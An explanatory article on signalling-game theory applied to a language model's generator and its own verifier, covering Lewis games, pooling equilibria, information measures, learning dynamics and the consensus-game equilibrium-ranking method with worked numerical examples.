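# Signalling games between a language model and its own verifier: when do generated answers carry information about correctness?

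## What is a signalling game, and how does a model that checks its own answers fit the description?

A signalling game models communication between two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and then acts. Both players' payoffs depend on how well the act suits the state. The philosopher David Lewis set out games of this form in his book *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea that meaning rests on convention. Economists and biologists have since used related models to study hiring, advertising and animal calls.

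Researchers on language models have used the theory of signalling games for a narrower purpose. A language model can answer a question and then judge whether its answer is right. Answering resembles the sender's role and judging resembles the receiver's, so the theory offers a way to study what information, if any, passes between them.

### The parts of the game

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which a company, Rayco, wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One is demanding and suits a person of high ability. The other is undemanding and suits a person of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her ability, while Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. Her ability is the state, what she says about it is the signal, and Rayco's choice of job is the act. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally and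 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to Sally and 3 to Rayco. Both get nothing if the job does not match her ability.

Sally follows a rule that assigns a signal to each state, and Rayco follows one that assigns a job to each signal. A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing their own rule while the other's stays the same. Suppose Sally reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. Neither has a reason to change, because Sally would get the wrong job if she lied, and Rayco would sometimes misplace her if it ignored her signal. Lewis calls this kind of equilibrium a signalling system, meaning that each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly.

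Sally could also say "my ability is low" when it is high, and the reverse, and she would still end up in the right job as long as Rayco takes each message to mean its opposite. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that a game with two states, two messages and two acts has exactly two signalling systems. The payoffs in this game don't favour one system over the other.

The game also has a pooling equilibrium, which economists also call babbling, in which the signal does not depend on the state. Sally says the same thing whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from it and gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because Rayco ignores what Sally says and her message does not depend on her ability.

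The Nash test has a gap here. It leaves open what Rayco would do on hearing a sentence that Sally never utters. Economists therefore tend to use a stricter standard, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which adds the receiver's beliefs to the description. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, gives three conditions:

1. Any signal that the sender uses in a given state is a best choice for her in that state, given how the receiver will respond.
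2. The receiver's act after every signal, including signals that nobody sends, is a best choice given what the receiver then believes.
3. After any signal that the sender does use, the receiver's belief follows from her rule by Bayes' rule.

Rayco may hold any belief after a signal that is never sent, but its act must make sense under some belief. This rules out threats that Rayco would never have reason to carry out. The truthful, reversed and pooling equilibria all meet this requirement.

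Sally's messages are cheap talk because she loses nothing by speaking, her words don't bind her, and Rayco cannot check them. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. The talk still affects both players' payoffs once the listener responds to it. Sally stays truthful because of common interest, the degree to which sender and receiver rank the receiver's acts alike in each state. A bare answer from a language model is also cheap talk until someone attaches a penalty or a test to it, since a false city name takes no more effort to generate than a true one.

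### How much a signal carries

A signal is informative if it changes the probability of some state. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe a measure due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms: take the probability of the state given the signal, divide it by the probability of the state without the signal, and take the logarithm to base 2. The average of this quantity over all pairs of state and signal, each weighted by how often it occurs, is the mutual information between them, in bits:

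I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) · log₂ [ P(s | m) / P(s) ]

When Sally tells the truth, each of her reports raises the probability of one state from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the signal carries 1 bit. The signal also carries 1 bit in the reversed language. In the pooling equilibrium, every ratio is 1, so the signal carries no information.

Now suppose the two states have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the signal again identifies the state perfectly. In the common state the ratio is 1/0.9 and its logarithm is about 0.15. In the rare state the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is about 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. No signal can carry more information than that about these states, because there was less uncertainty to remove.

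If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a verifier that always outputs "correct" is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry zero bits of information about which answers are correct. A flawless verifier's verdicts would carry 0.47 bits, the ceiling in this case. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a verifier can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the receiver does with the signal, only on the probabilities of the states and the sender's rule. If Rayco responded to each truthful report with the worst possible job, as in a case that Shea and colleagues discuss, the reports would still carry their full bit.

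### Two questions to one model

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to query a language model about a question and its candidate answers. The generative query asks for an answer and yields P(answer | question, "correct"), where "correct" stands for a prompt that requests a correct answer. The discriminative query supplies an answer, asks whether it is correct and yields P("correct" | question, answer). The model is the generator in the first role and the verifier in the second, though some papers call the verifier a "discriminator" or "validator". Changing "Answer:" to "Incorrect Answer:" in the generative prompt requests a wrong answer instead.

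One would expect the two queries to agree, since they draw on the same model. They often don't, and part of the reason is harmless. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, yet a generator will favour the commoner one. They make the point precise with an idealised agent that is uncertain which answers are valid. When it generates, it draws one possible list of valid answers according to its beliefs and then picks an answer from that list. It follows that

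P(agent gives y) = P(agent judges y valid) × (average chance of picking y when y is valid).

The last factor does not depend on how certain the agent is. If an agent is asked for an example of a noble gas and is certain of all seven, it gives each a verdict of 1. But its seven answer probabilities must add up to 1, and the one for oganesson may be close to 0.

If word frequency were the only cause of the gap between generator and verifier, correcting for how common each wording is would close it. Rodriguez and colleagues tested such a correction on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, using examples of everyday categories. They took an answer's log-probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer and subtracted its log-probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. The raw generator score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 67% of the time, and the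 corrected score did so about 81% of the time. The correction also raised the score's correlation with the verifier's score from 0.32 to 0.48. So word frequency explains a good share of the disagreement, at least on that task, but much of it remains.

Some of the remainder comes from training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested how well they could recognise and produce those facts as training went on. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated material damaged production more than recognition. When the researchers then replaced an answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap between recognition and production on old share prices and basketball scores. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of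 unsolved questions, also found that a stronger generator is not necessarily a stronger verifier.

Jacob and colleagues list two other causes, both in the queries themselves. A generator may spread its probability over several contradictory answers, and a verifier may change its verdict when the question is rephrased or have badly calibrated confidence.

### Two ways to make a game of it

A generator and a verifier can be the sender and receiver in a signalling game without having wishes. Lewis assumed rational players, but Skyrms showed that natural selection or simple trial-and-error learning can replace rational choice, as *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts. The game needs only a rule for each player and a process that keeps the rules with higher payoffs, where a payoff is a number used in that process.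 For a language model, the process may be training, or a calculation that adjusts the generator's and verifier's probabilities without changing the model itself. When a coding agent simply reviews its own patch, with no training and no such calculation, there are no payoffs and the game is at most an analogy.

What the state should be is less obvious, and researchers have cast it in two ways.

| | State: the instructed label | State: actual correctness |
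|---|---|---|
| What it is | The word "correct" or "incorrect", picked at random, which tells the generator what kind of answer to give | Whether the answer is true in the world |
| Who knows it | The generator | Neither player for certain; an outside grader may hold a ground-truth label |
| Signal | The answer | The answer, perhaps with reasoning or evidence |
| Verifier's act | Guess the label | Accept or reject the answer |
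| Generator's payoff | 1 if the verifier guesses the label, otherwise 0 | The designer's choice: a reward for a right answer, for acceptance, or for some mix |
| Verifier's payoff | 1 if it guesses the label, otherwise 0 | A reward for a verdict that matches the ground-truth label |
| Example | The consensus game of Jacob and colleagues | Prover–verifier games |

The game in the left-hand column closely fits Lewis's description. The state is chosen at random and shown to the generator but not the verifier, and both receive the same payoff. Because the two labels are equally likely, a perfect signal carries 1 bit, however hard the question is. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a later game, for questions about medical images, in which again only the generator is shown the state.

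The right-hand column is closer to what most people want from a self-check, but it fits the description of a signalling game less well. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a prover–verifier game as one in which developers train one model to produce correct answers and a second to accept or reject them. The generator may be wrong without any sign of it in its own probabilities, whereas Sally knows her ability. Correctness also isn't fixed before the signal is sent, because it depends on which answer the generator chooses. Defining the state as the full list of which possible answers are right avoids this second problem, much as in Rodriguez and colleagues' idealised agent.

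In Lewis's game, the receiver learns about the state only from the signal, but a verifier that shares the generator's weights has already learned from the same text. It may favour Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace before the generator proposes it. It may also share the generator's mistakes.

A generator and verifier can succeed at the game even when the generator gives false answers. Jacob and colleagues describe a generator that is asked where Obama was born and answers "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect. If the verifier interprets the two cities accordingly, both players earn the maximum payoff, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The answer carries a full bit of information about the instructed label, but it is false whenever that label is "correct".

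A message is informative if it changes the probability of a state, honest if it matches what the sender believes, and true if it matches the world, so a message can be informative without being true. Rodriguez and colleagues' idealised agent never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when the prompt asks for a correct one, but if its beliefs are mistaken, its answers will be honest but false. If everyone knows that a generator is infallible, its answers are true but carry no information about whether they are correct, because everyone already knew they would be.

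Agreement between generator and verifier also doesn't establish that an answer is correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether their own output had it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for a single valid example of a concept but only 0.60 for a list of examples. In a clinical test, the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This correlation across ten models in one field doesn't show that consistency causes error, but it is enough to rule out agreement as a substitute for correctness.

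When does a generated answer give the model's own verifier information about whether the answer is correct, and when is an outside cost, check or label needed to supply what the generator and verifier cannot?

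## How does a signal come to carry information when both sides want the same thing?

Communication should be easiest when the sender and the receiver always get the same payoff, because neither can gain by misleading the other. The consensus game of Jacob and colleagues is an example. But shared payoffs don't determine what a signal will mean, or whether it will mean anything.

The smallest example has two states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B), and two acts (1 and 2). Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. For now, the two states are equally likely.

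### The sixteen pairings

Each player has four possible strategies. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) gives the average payoff for every pairing of strategies. Both players receive the same payoff in each pairing, shown below.

| | Act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
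| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two pairings with a payoff of 1 are the signalling systems. Signal A means state 1 in one system and state 2 in the other, but both have the same payoff and carry 1 bit. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) notes that a game with n states, n signals and n acts has n! signalling systems. That is 6 for three states and 40,320 for eight.

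The four pairings in the bottom right-hand corner are pooling equilibria. As with Sally and Rayco, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so they would have to change together to get a better result.

In a signalling system, a player who changes strategy alone gets a lower payoff. Game theorists call such an equilibrium strict, and Huttegger shows that the signalling systems are the only strict equilibria in games of this kind. In a pooling equilibrium, a player can't raise their payoff by changing strategy alone, but can always make some change without lowering it.

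### Agreement, precedent and salience

In Huttegger's account, Lewis argued that two players can settle on one signalling system rather than the other without agreeing to it. He was replying to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had objected that people need some language in order to agree, so agreement cannot explain the first language. Lewis said that people may instead follow precedent, carrying on with whatever has worked in earlier dealings, or salience, picking the option that stands out. In his example, someone comes across a patch of quicksand and warns later travellers by sinking a scarecrow in it up to the chest.

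Lewis explained why a convention lasts by appealing to common knowledge. Each player knows the payoffs and that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on, so neither has reason to suspect that the other will switch.

Skyrms asked where the players' common knowledge comes from if they cannot yet communicate. He also noted that salience does not help when the options are perfectly symmetrical, as A and B are here. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only for a traveller who already sees it as standing for a person. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden have defended Lewis by arguing that he derives common knowledge from shared background information and shared habits of inference, but Huttegger replies that this sharing also needs explaining.

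These objections are strong against Lewis's theory as an account of how the first language arose, but weaker when the players already share a language, as they do when both are queries to one model.

### Learning from success

Skyrms's own answer is that players can reach a signalling system without understanding the game. In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, analysed a very simple learning rule that uses urns filled with balls:

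1. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Each sender's urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. Each receiver's urn starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2.
2. A fair coin picks the state. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal marked on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it.
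4. Both players put their balls back. If the act matched the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. If it didn't, the urns stay as they were.

At first the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws act 2. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, so in state 2 the sender will choose A with probability 2/3. The receiver will respond to A with act 2 with the same probability. Over all possible draws, their chance of success in the next round has risen from 0.5 to 37/72, or about 0.514. This small advantage makes the successes that strengthen it slightly more likely.

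The proof follows one quantity. Let x₁A be the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and define the other three shares in the same way. Then let

Q = x₁A · x₂B − x₁B · x₂A.

Q is zero exactly when the sender is as likely to send A in one state as in the other, so the signal carries no information. Argiento and colleagues show that whenever Q is not zero, each round on average moves it further from zero until the players reach a signalling system. A positive Q leads towards the system in which A means state 1, and a negative Q towards the one in which A means state 2. Random variation keeps the process from settling at zero. With probability 1 the players' success rate approaches 100%, and each system emerges half the time.

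A signal can take many rounds to become informative. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran this game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. Success rates were typically above 99.9% by the end, but three runs were still below 80% and needed more rounds to catch up.

The players in this model need feedback after each round on whether the act matched the state. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or have a concept of meaning. The feedback is easy to provide when the state is an instructed label, because whoever drew the label can compare it with the verifier's guess. When the state is actual correctness, the feedback requires a ground-truth label.

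Evolution can take the place of learning. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, uses a standard model called the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of a population that follows some strategy, then

dx/dt = x · (payoff of that strategy − average payoff in the population).

Strategies spread, through offspring or imitation, when they do better than average. Because senders and receivers always receive the same payoff, the average payoff never falls, so the population cannot cycle and must settle at an equilibrium. For two equally likely states, Huttegger proves that almost every starting mix of strategies leads to a signalling system.

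In his version of the model, each individual both sends and receives signals. Its sending and receiving strategies may not match, so an individual may be unable to understand its own signals. Selection removes such individuals in this game.

### When ignoring the signal pays nearly as well

In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". He later wrote "I was wrong", and one reason is that meaning is not certain to emerge when one state is much more common than the other.

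Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who always does act 1 earns 0.9, only 0.1 less than in a signalling system. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a population in which every receiver does this, while half the senders always send A and half always send B. A sender who starts to distinguish the states gains nothing, because every receiver ignores the signal. A receiver who starts to act on the signal earns only 0.5, because the signals are unrelated to the state.

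If a share m of the senders used A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the rest stayed as they were, a receiver who listened would have an expected payoff of m + (1 − m)/2. That is more than 0.9, the payoff from ignoring the signal, only if m is above 0.8. When the states are equally likely, ignoring the signal gives 0.5, so a receiver does better by listening as soon as m is above zero.

A verifier that accepts every answer from a generator that is right 90% of the time is in much the same position. Skyrms notes that as the states become more unequal in probability, pooling becomes more likely but reduces the players' payoffs less. It still removes all the information, since the signal could have carried 0.47 bits and carries none. The consensus game avoids this problem because its two labels are equally likely.

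Random variation can free a population from pooling, though not always. Hofbauer and Huttegger let a small fraction of senders and receivers switch to a random strategy, at rates ε and δ respectively. If p is the probability of the common state, pooling remains a stable outcome when

δ/ε < 2(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²).

If both sides experiment at the same rate, pooling is stable once p passes about 0.79. At p = 0.9, receivers would have to experiment more than about 1.56 times as often as senders to be sure of escaping pooling. Equal rates are always enough in a simplified game with two sender strategies and three receiver strategies, but not in the full game. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, a later review by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), gives the impression that they are always enough.

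Other changes to the game matter as well:

- **Stakes.** Predators may be rare, but an animal that ignores the alarm call for them pays heavily. In the example above, if a correct act in the rare state paid 9 instead of 1, the two states would matter equally and ignoring the signal would earn only half of what was available. A designer could likewise pay a verifier nine times as much for catching a wrong answer as for accepting a right one.
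- **Who meets whom.** Signallers do better if they mostly meet their own kind. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, Skyrms finds that an evenly mixed pooling population becomes unstable at a correlation of about 0.45, where 0 means random meetings and 1 means that each type meets only itself.
- **The cost of attention.** If sending one of the signals and listening both cost something, pooling can become a strict equilibrium, and then a few innovators cannot dislodge it.

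### Stuck halfway

With three states, the players can get stuck in a partial pooling equilibrium even if all the states are equally likely. For example, the sender might use signal A for both state 1 and state 2, and use B and C interchangeably for state 3. The receiver does act 3 on B or C, and guesses between acts 1 and 2 on A. They succeed two times in three, and the signal carries about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58.

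Neither the sender nor the receiver can improve this arrangement alone, even though B and C do the same job and one of them could stand for state 2 instead. A sender who tries C in state 2 always gets act 3, whereas A worked half the time. A receiver who responds to C with act 2 also fails, because senders still use C in state 3. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, worked out exactly which strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that no innovator can do better against them, though some may do equally well. Evolution can leave a population stuck with such a strategy, with two signals for one state or one signal for two states.

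How often this happens depends on the size of the game and on how the players learn. In Kevin Zollman's simulations of the replicator dynamics, cited by Skyrms, 4.7% of three-state runs ended in partial pooling. In Barrett's urn simulations, about 10% of runs failed to reach a signalling system with three states, 22% with four and 59% with eight, although every run did better than chance. Argiento and colleagues had wondered whether runs like these were stuck or only slow. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proved that some are stuck. In the long run, if a state is linked to a signal, either the state has no other signal or the signal has no other state. Any arrangement that meets this condition, including the example above, is a possible end point.

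Populations can escape these traps, though. The balance between B and C doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can drift until one of them falls out of use, and Huttegger points out that a signalling system can then take over. Skyrms reports that with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, simulated populations always ended up close to a signalling system.

Barrett found that learning from failure also helps. When players removed one ball after each failure, the share of successful runs in the four-state game rose from 78% to 99%, but when they removed two, it was only 76%. Having more signals than states helped too. In a set of 200 three-state runs, 12% failed with three signals, 1.5% with four and none with five.

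Signalling systems emerge much less often when the states are not equally likely. When Barrett gave three states probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, none of 100 runs reached a signalling system. In 37 of them the success rate was 0.8, which is what a receiver gets by always choosing the act that matches the most common state.

Common interest makes an informative equilibrium possible, and stable once the players reach it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tests simple gradient-type learning rules on games with two states, two signals and two acts, and measures convergence against each game's set of equilibria. Some of those games have both a pooling equilibrium, in which the signal carries no information, and one that separates the states. Others have only pooling equilibria. A report that a learning method converges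 therefore doesn't show that the resulting signal is informative.

### Starting with a language

Lewis's players begin with signals that mean nothing, whereas people and language models begin with words that already have meaning. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens define equilibrium so that information must be conveyed by the literal meaning of the message. Under this definition, the reversed language, in which Sally says "my ability is low" when it is high, is not an equilibrium.

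The meanings words already have can also break up pooling, as Joseph Farrell argued in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). When Sally says nothing about her ability, Rayco gives her the undemanding job. Now she unexpectedly says "my ability is high". Nobody has used this sentence in the game before, but Rayco speaks English and understands it. Rayco also has a reason to believe her, because being believed would raise an able Sally's payoff from 0 to 2 but lower a less able Sally's from 1 to 0. Farrell rejects an equilibrium if the senders described by some unused message, and only those senders, would want the receiver to believe it. In Sally's game, truth-telling passes this test and pooling does not, though in some other games no equilibrium passes.

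Farrell's test has some experimental support. In *Meaning and credibility in the lab*, Lai and Lim (2018) gave people games in which messages had literal meanings. They found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when that equilibrium passed the test.

*Language, meaning and games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) adds a very weak preference for honesty, so that players avoid lying only when a lie would not raise their payoff. The paper applies this to a game of Robert Aumann's in which two players each choose c or d. They get 9 each if both choose c and 7 each if both choose d. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each player wants the other to choose c whatever they plan to do, so a promise to play c carries no information, and Aumann concluded that cautious players would both choose d.

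In Demichelis and Weibull's version, players who plan to choose d would rather say so. This leaves "I will play c" unused, so a few newcomers can use it to recognise one another and earn 9. Only the outcome in which everyone chooses c is stable over time.

This result requires a language with a message for each act and one that commits the speaker to nothing, and both players must understand the messages in the same way. Even then, some players may lie in equilibrium. The messages describe what the speaker will do, not the state of the world, so the result doesn't apply directly to Lewis's game.

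Players can also start from a message's literal meaning and infer more from it. In *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016), a listener sees a robot and a green monster, both in red hats, and receives the message "red hat". The message fits both, but a speaker who meant the monster could have sent "green monster", so a thoughtful listener picks the robot. People differed in how many steps of this reasoning they took, and a model that allowed for these differences predicted their choices better than one that treated everyone alike. The listener gains the extra information only by judging the speaker's reasoning correctly.

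A generator and a verifier drawn from the same model should share a vocabulary, but in the consensus game this helps only as far as the two roles agree about the facts. The generator is supposed to give a true answer if its label is "correct" and a false one if its label is "incorrect", and the verifier has to infer the label from the answer. If the answer is "Honolulu", the verifier can understand it as a claim that Obama was born there, but has to rely on its own view of where he was born to infer the label.

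Such agreement acts like unequal starting contents in the urn model. Argiento and colleagues note that the players then still reach one of the two signalling systems, but the two are no longer equally likely. Both systems have the same payoffs, so if the players avoid the equilibrium in which "Nairobi" stands for "correct", it is because of where they started.

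## In the consensus game, what does the answer tell the verifier?

The answer indicates whether the generator was told to answer correctly or incorrectly. It is evidence of the truth only to the extent that the model's own probabilities, which the game starts from, were already accurate.

Jacob and colleagues designed the game to get a single ranking of answers from a model that ranks them differently when queried as a generator and as a verifier. They wanted the result to be coherent, meaning that generator and verifier agree about which candidate answers are correct, and reasonable, meaning that both stay as close as possible to the model's outputs before the game. They call the procedure equilibrium-ranking.

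### The rules

The game needs a question and a fixed list of candidate answers. In a multiple-choice test, the candidates are the options. For open questions, the researchers sampled candidates from the model itself, 10 per question for a test of common misconceptions and 20 for school mathematics. If every sample is wrong, the game can only produce a wrong answer.

A fair coin picks the instructed label v, which only the generator sees. The generator picks a candidate y with probability G(y | v), and the verifier guesses the label v with probability V(v | y). The two sets of probabilities, G and V, are the players' policies. Since both players get 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, their expected payoff is the same:

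u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y G(y | v) · V(v | y)

The ½ is the chance of each label, and the rest is the chance that the label survives the trip from generator to verifier.

### Fourteen ways to win

The payoff formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so the candidates are only names in it. Suppose the players swap two names, treating "Nairobi" as they had treated "Honolulu" and vice versa. The sum then has the same terms in a different order, so the payoff is unchanged, and so is the payoff from every possible deviation. Swapping names therefore turns any equilibrium into another equilibrium. Applied to the truthful equilibrium, the swap gives the "Nairobi" equilibrium that Jacob and colleagues describe.

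The generator and verifier can get the maximum payoff without identifying the true option. The verifier only has to sort the options into a "correct" pile and an "incorrect" pile, with at least one option in each, and the generator has to pick from the pile that matches its label. Four options allow 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such sortings, and longer lists allow more. All 14 give the same payoff, but if exactly one option is true, only one sorting is right. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) proves that the game has more than one perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

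Equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee coherence either. Jacob and colleagues write that to get a nonzero payoff, the players must agree on which messages mean "correct". But they still get ½ in the pooling equilibrium, where the answer doesn't depend on the label.

An answer can identify the label perfectly and still carry no information about which option is true. Suppose that on every two-option question, the generator gives the option that comes first alphabetically if its label is "correct" and the other option if its label is "incorrect". A verifier that knows this code always identifies the label, so the answer carries a full bit about it. But if the true option is equally likely to come first or second, an answer given under "correct" is true half the time and carries zero bits about which option is true.

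A code that was wrong on every question would still be useful to someone who knew to reverse it. But equilibrium-ranking solves a separate game for each question, so nothing in the payoff makes the code consistent across questions.

One of the paper's tests also illustrates that what the labels stand for depends on the prompts and on how the model responds to them. For questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the researchers replaced the two prompts but kept the game and its payoff the same. The "correct" prompt became an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the "incorrect" prompt became an instruction to be the opposite.

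MIT News' *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* reports that the two components reach consensus on an answer that "accurately reflects reality" and fits their initial beliefs. The method aims, roughly, for an answer that fits those beliefs, and the answer may also be accurate if the beliefs are good. Like the idealised agent of Rodriguez and colleagues, a model can be fully consistent and still hold false beliefs.

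### Where the model's opinion comes in

Since the payoff can't tell the truthful equilibrium from the others, Jacob and colleagues use the language model to choose. They query it in both roles and turn the results into initial policies, G₁ and V₁. Writing P for the model's raw probabilities, and leaving out the question, which is the same throughout:

G₁(y | v) ∝ P(y | v) / Σ_v′ P(y | v′)

V₁(v | y) ∝ P(v | y) / Σ_y′ P(v | y′)

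The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to sum to 1, over the candidates for the generator and over the two labels for the verifier.

The division can change which answer ranks first. Suppose the raw generator gives "Nairobi" a probability of 0.6 when prompted to answer correctly and 0.8 when prompted to answer incorrectly, while "Honolulu" gets 0.3 and 0.1. Under the prompt for a correct answer, Nairobi is twice as likely as Honolulu. But Nairobi is likely under either prompt, while Honolulu is three times as likely under the prompt for a correct answer as under the other. The formula gives Honolulu 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and Nairobi 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, and after scaling Honolulu has 0.64 of the probability. This resembles the correction for common wordings that Rodriguez and colleagues tested.

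The verifier's formula deals with a different fault, a tendency to approve every answer. If the raw verifier gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 for Honolulu and 0.8 for Nairobi, it accepts both. The division leaves only the difference between the candidates, so the verifier then favours "correct" for Honolulu (0.61) and "incorrect" for Nairobi (0.59).

This depends on the model behaving differently under the two prompts. MIT News reports that the system struggled with mathematical word problems because it couldn't generate wrong answers. If a generator gives the same answers whatever its label, the game starts from a policy that contains little information about correctness.

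To hold the players near these initial policies, the researchers subtract a penalty from each player's payoff. The generator's becomes

u_G = u − λ · D(G ‖ G₁)

with one such penalty for each label. The verifier has a matching penalty for each candidate answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ G · log(G/G₁), which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they part. The number λ sets how much a given departure costs.

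The idea came from board games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) built an agent for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, and penalised it for straying from a policy that imitated human players. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high. Staying close to human play made sense there because the researchers wanted the agent's play to look human. In the consensus game, the corresponding policy is the model's initial opinion, and staying close to it is desirable only where that opinion carries some information about correctness.

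### How equilibrium-ranking computes a result

The players start from G₁ and V₁ and adjust their policies round by round, using an algorithm called piKL from the Diplomacy paper. After t rounds the generator has an average score for each candidate under each label:

Q_G(y | v) = (1/2t) · [V₁(v | y) + … + V_t(v | y)]

This is half the average probability with which the verifier has been reading y as v. The generator's next policy is

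G_{t+1}(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q_G(y | v) + λ log G₁(y | v)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] }

where η is a learning rate. The verifier does the same with the roles exchanged. Each player therefore shifts towards what has been working with the other, while G₁ or V₁ stays in the formula in every round.

In their main experiments, Jacob and colleagues set η and λ to 0.1 for both players and ran 5,000 rounds per question, without changing the model's weights. Each round took about 40 microseconds, so the game added about a fifth of a second per question to the time spent querying the model. After the last round, one can rank the candidates by the generator's probability of giving each under the label "correct", or by the verifier's probability of calling each "correct".

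### One true answer and one false one

An example with two candidate answers, one true and one false, shows what the penalty can and can't do. Let g be the probability that the generator gives the true answer when given the label "correct", and assume it gives the false answer with the same probability when given the label "incorrect". Let d be the probability that the verifier gives either answer the right label. The shared payoff is gd + (1 − g)(1 − d).

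Suppose the model starts with g = 0.4 and d = 0.7, so the generator leans slightly the wrong way and the verifier leans the right way.

As the rounds go on, 1/(ηt) shrinks to nothing. If the policies come to rest, their averages settle on the same values, and the update rules reduce to two equations. They use log-odds, logit p = log[p/(1 − p)]:

logit g = logit 0.4 + (2d − 1)/(2λ)

logit d = logit 0.7 + (2g − 1)/(2λ)

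The first term on each side is the player's initial preference, −0.405 for the generator and 0.847 for the verifier. The second term is the other player's influence, which is stronger when λ is smaller.

At λ = 0.1 the pull is multiplied by 5. Substituting d = 0.9968 into the first equation gives −0.405 + 5 × 0.9936 = 4.563, the log-odds of 0.990. Substituting g = 0.9897 into the second gives 0.847 + 5 × 0.9794 = 5.744, the log-odds of 0.997. So g ≈ 0.990 and d ≈ 0.997 is a truthful equilibrium.

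With d = 0.0163, the first equation gives −0.405 − 5 × 0.9674 = −5.242, the log-odds of 0.0053. With g = 0.0053, the second gives 0.847 − 5 × 0.9894 = −4.100, the log-odds of 0.0163. These values are therefore also an equilibrium, so the "Nairobi" equilibrium still exists under the penalty. In it, the generator almost always gives the false answer when its label is "correct", and the verifier almost always calls that answer correct.

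| λ | Equilibrium | g | d | Verifier guesses the label | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (initial policies) | 0.400 | 0.700 | 46.0% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Truthful | 0.990 | 0.997 | 98.7% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | False | 0.005 | 0.016 | 97.9% | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | The only one | 0.852 | 0.931 | 80.4% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | The only one | 0.498 | 0.699 | 49.9% | 0.00 |

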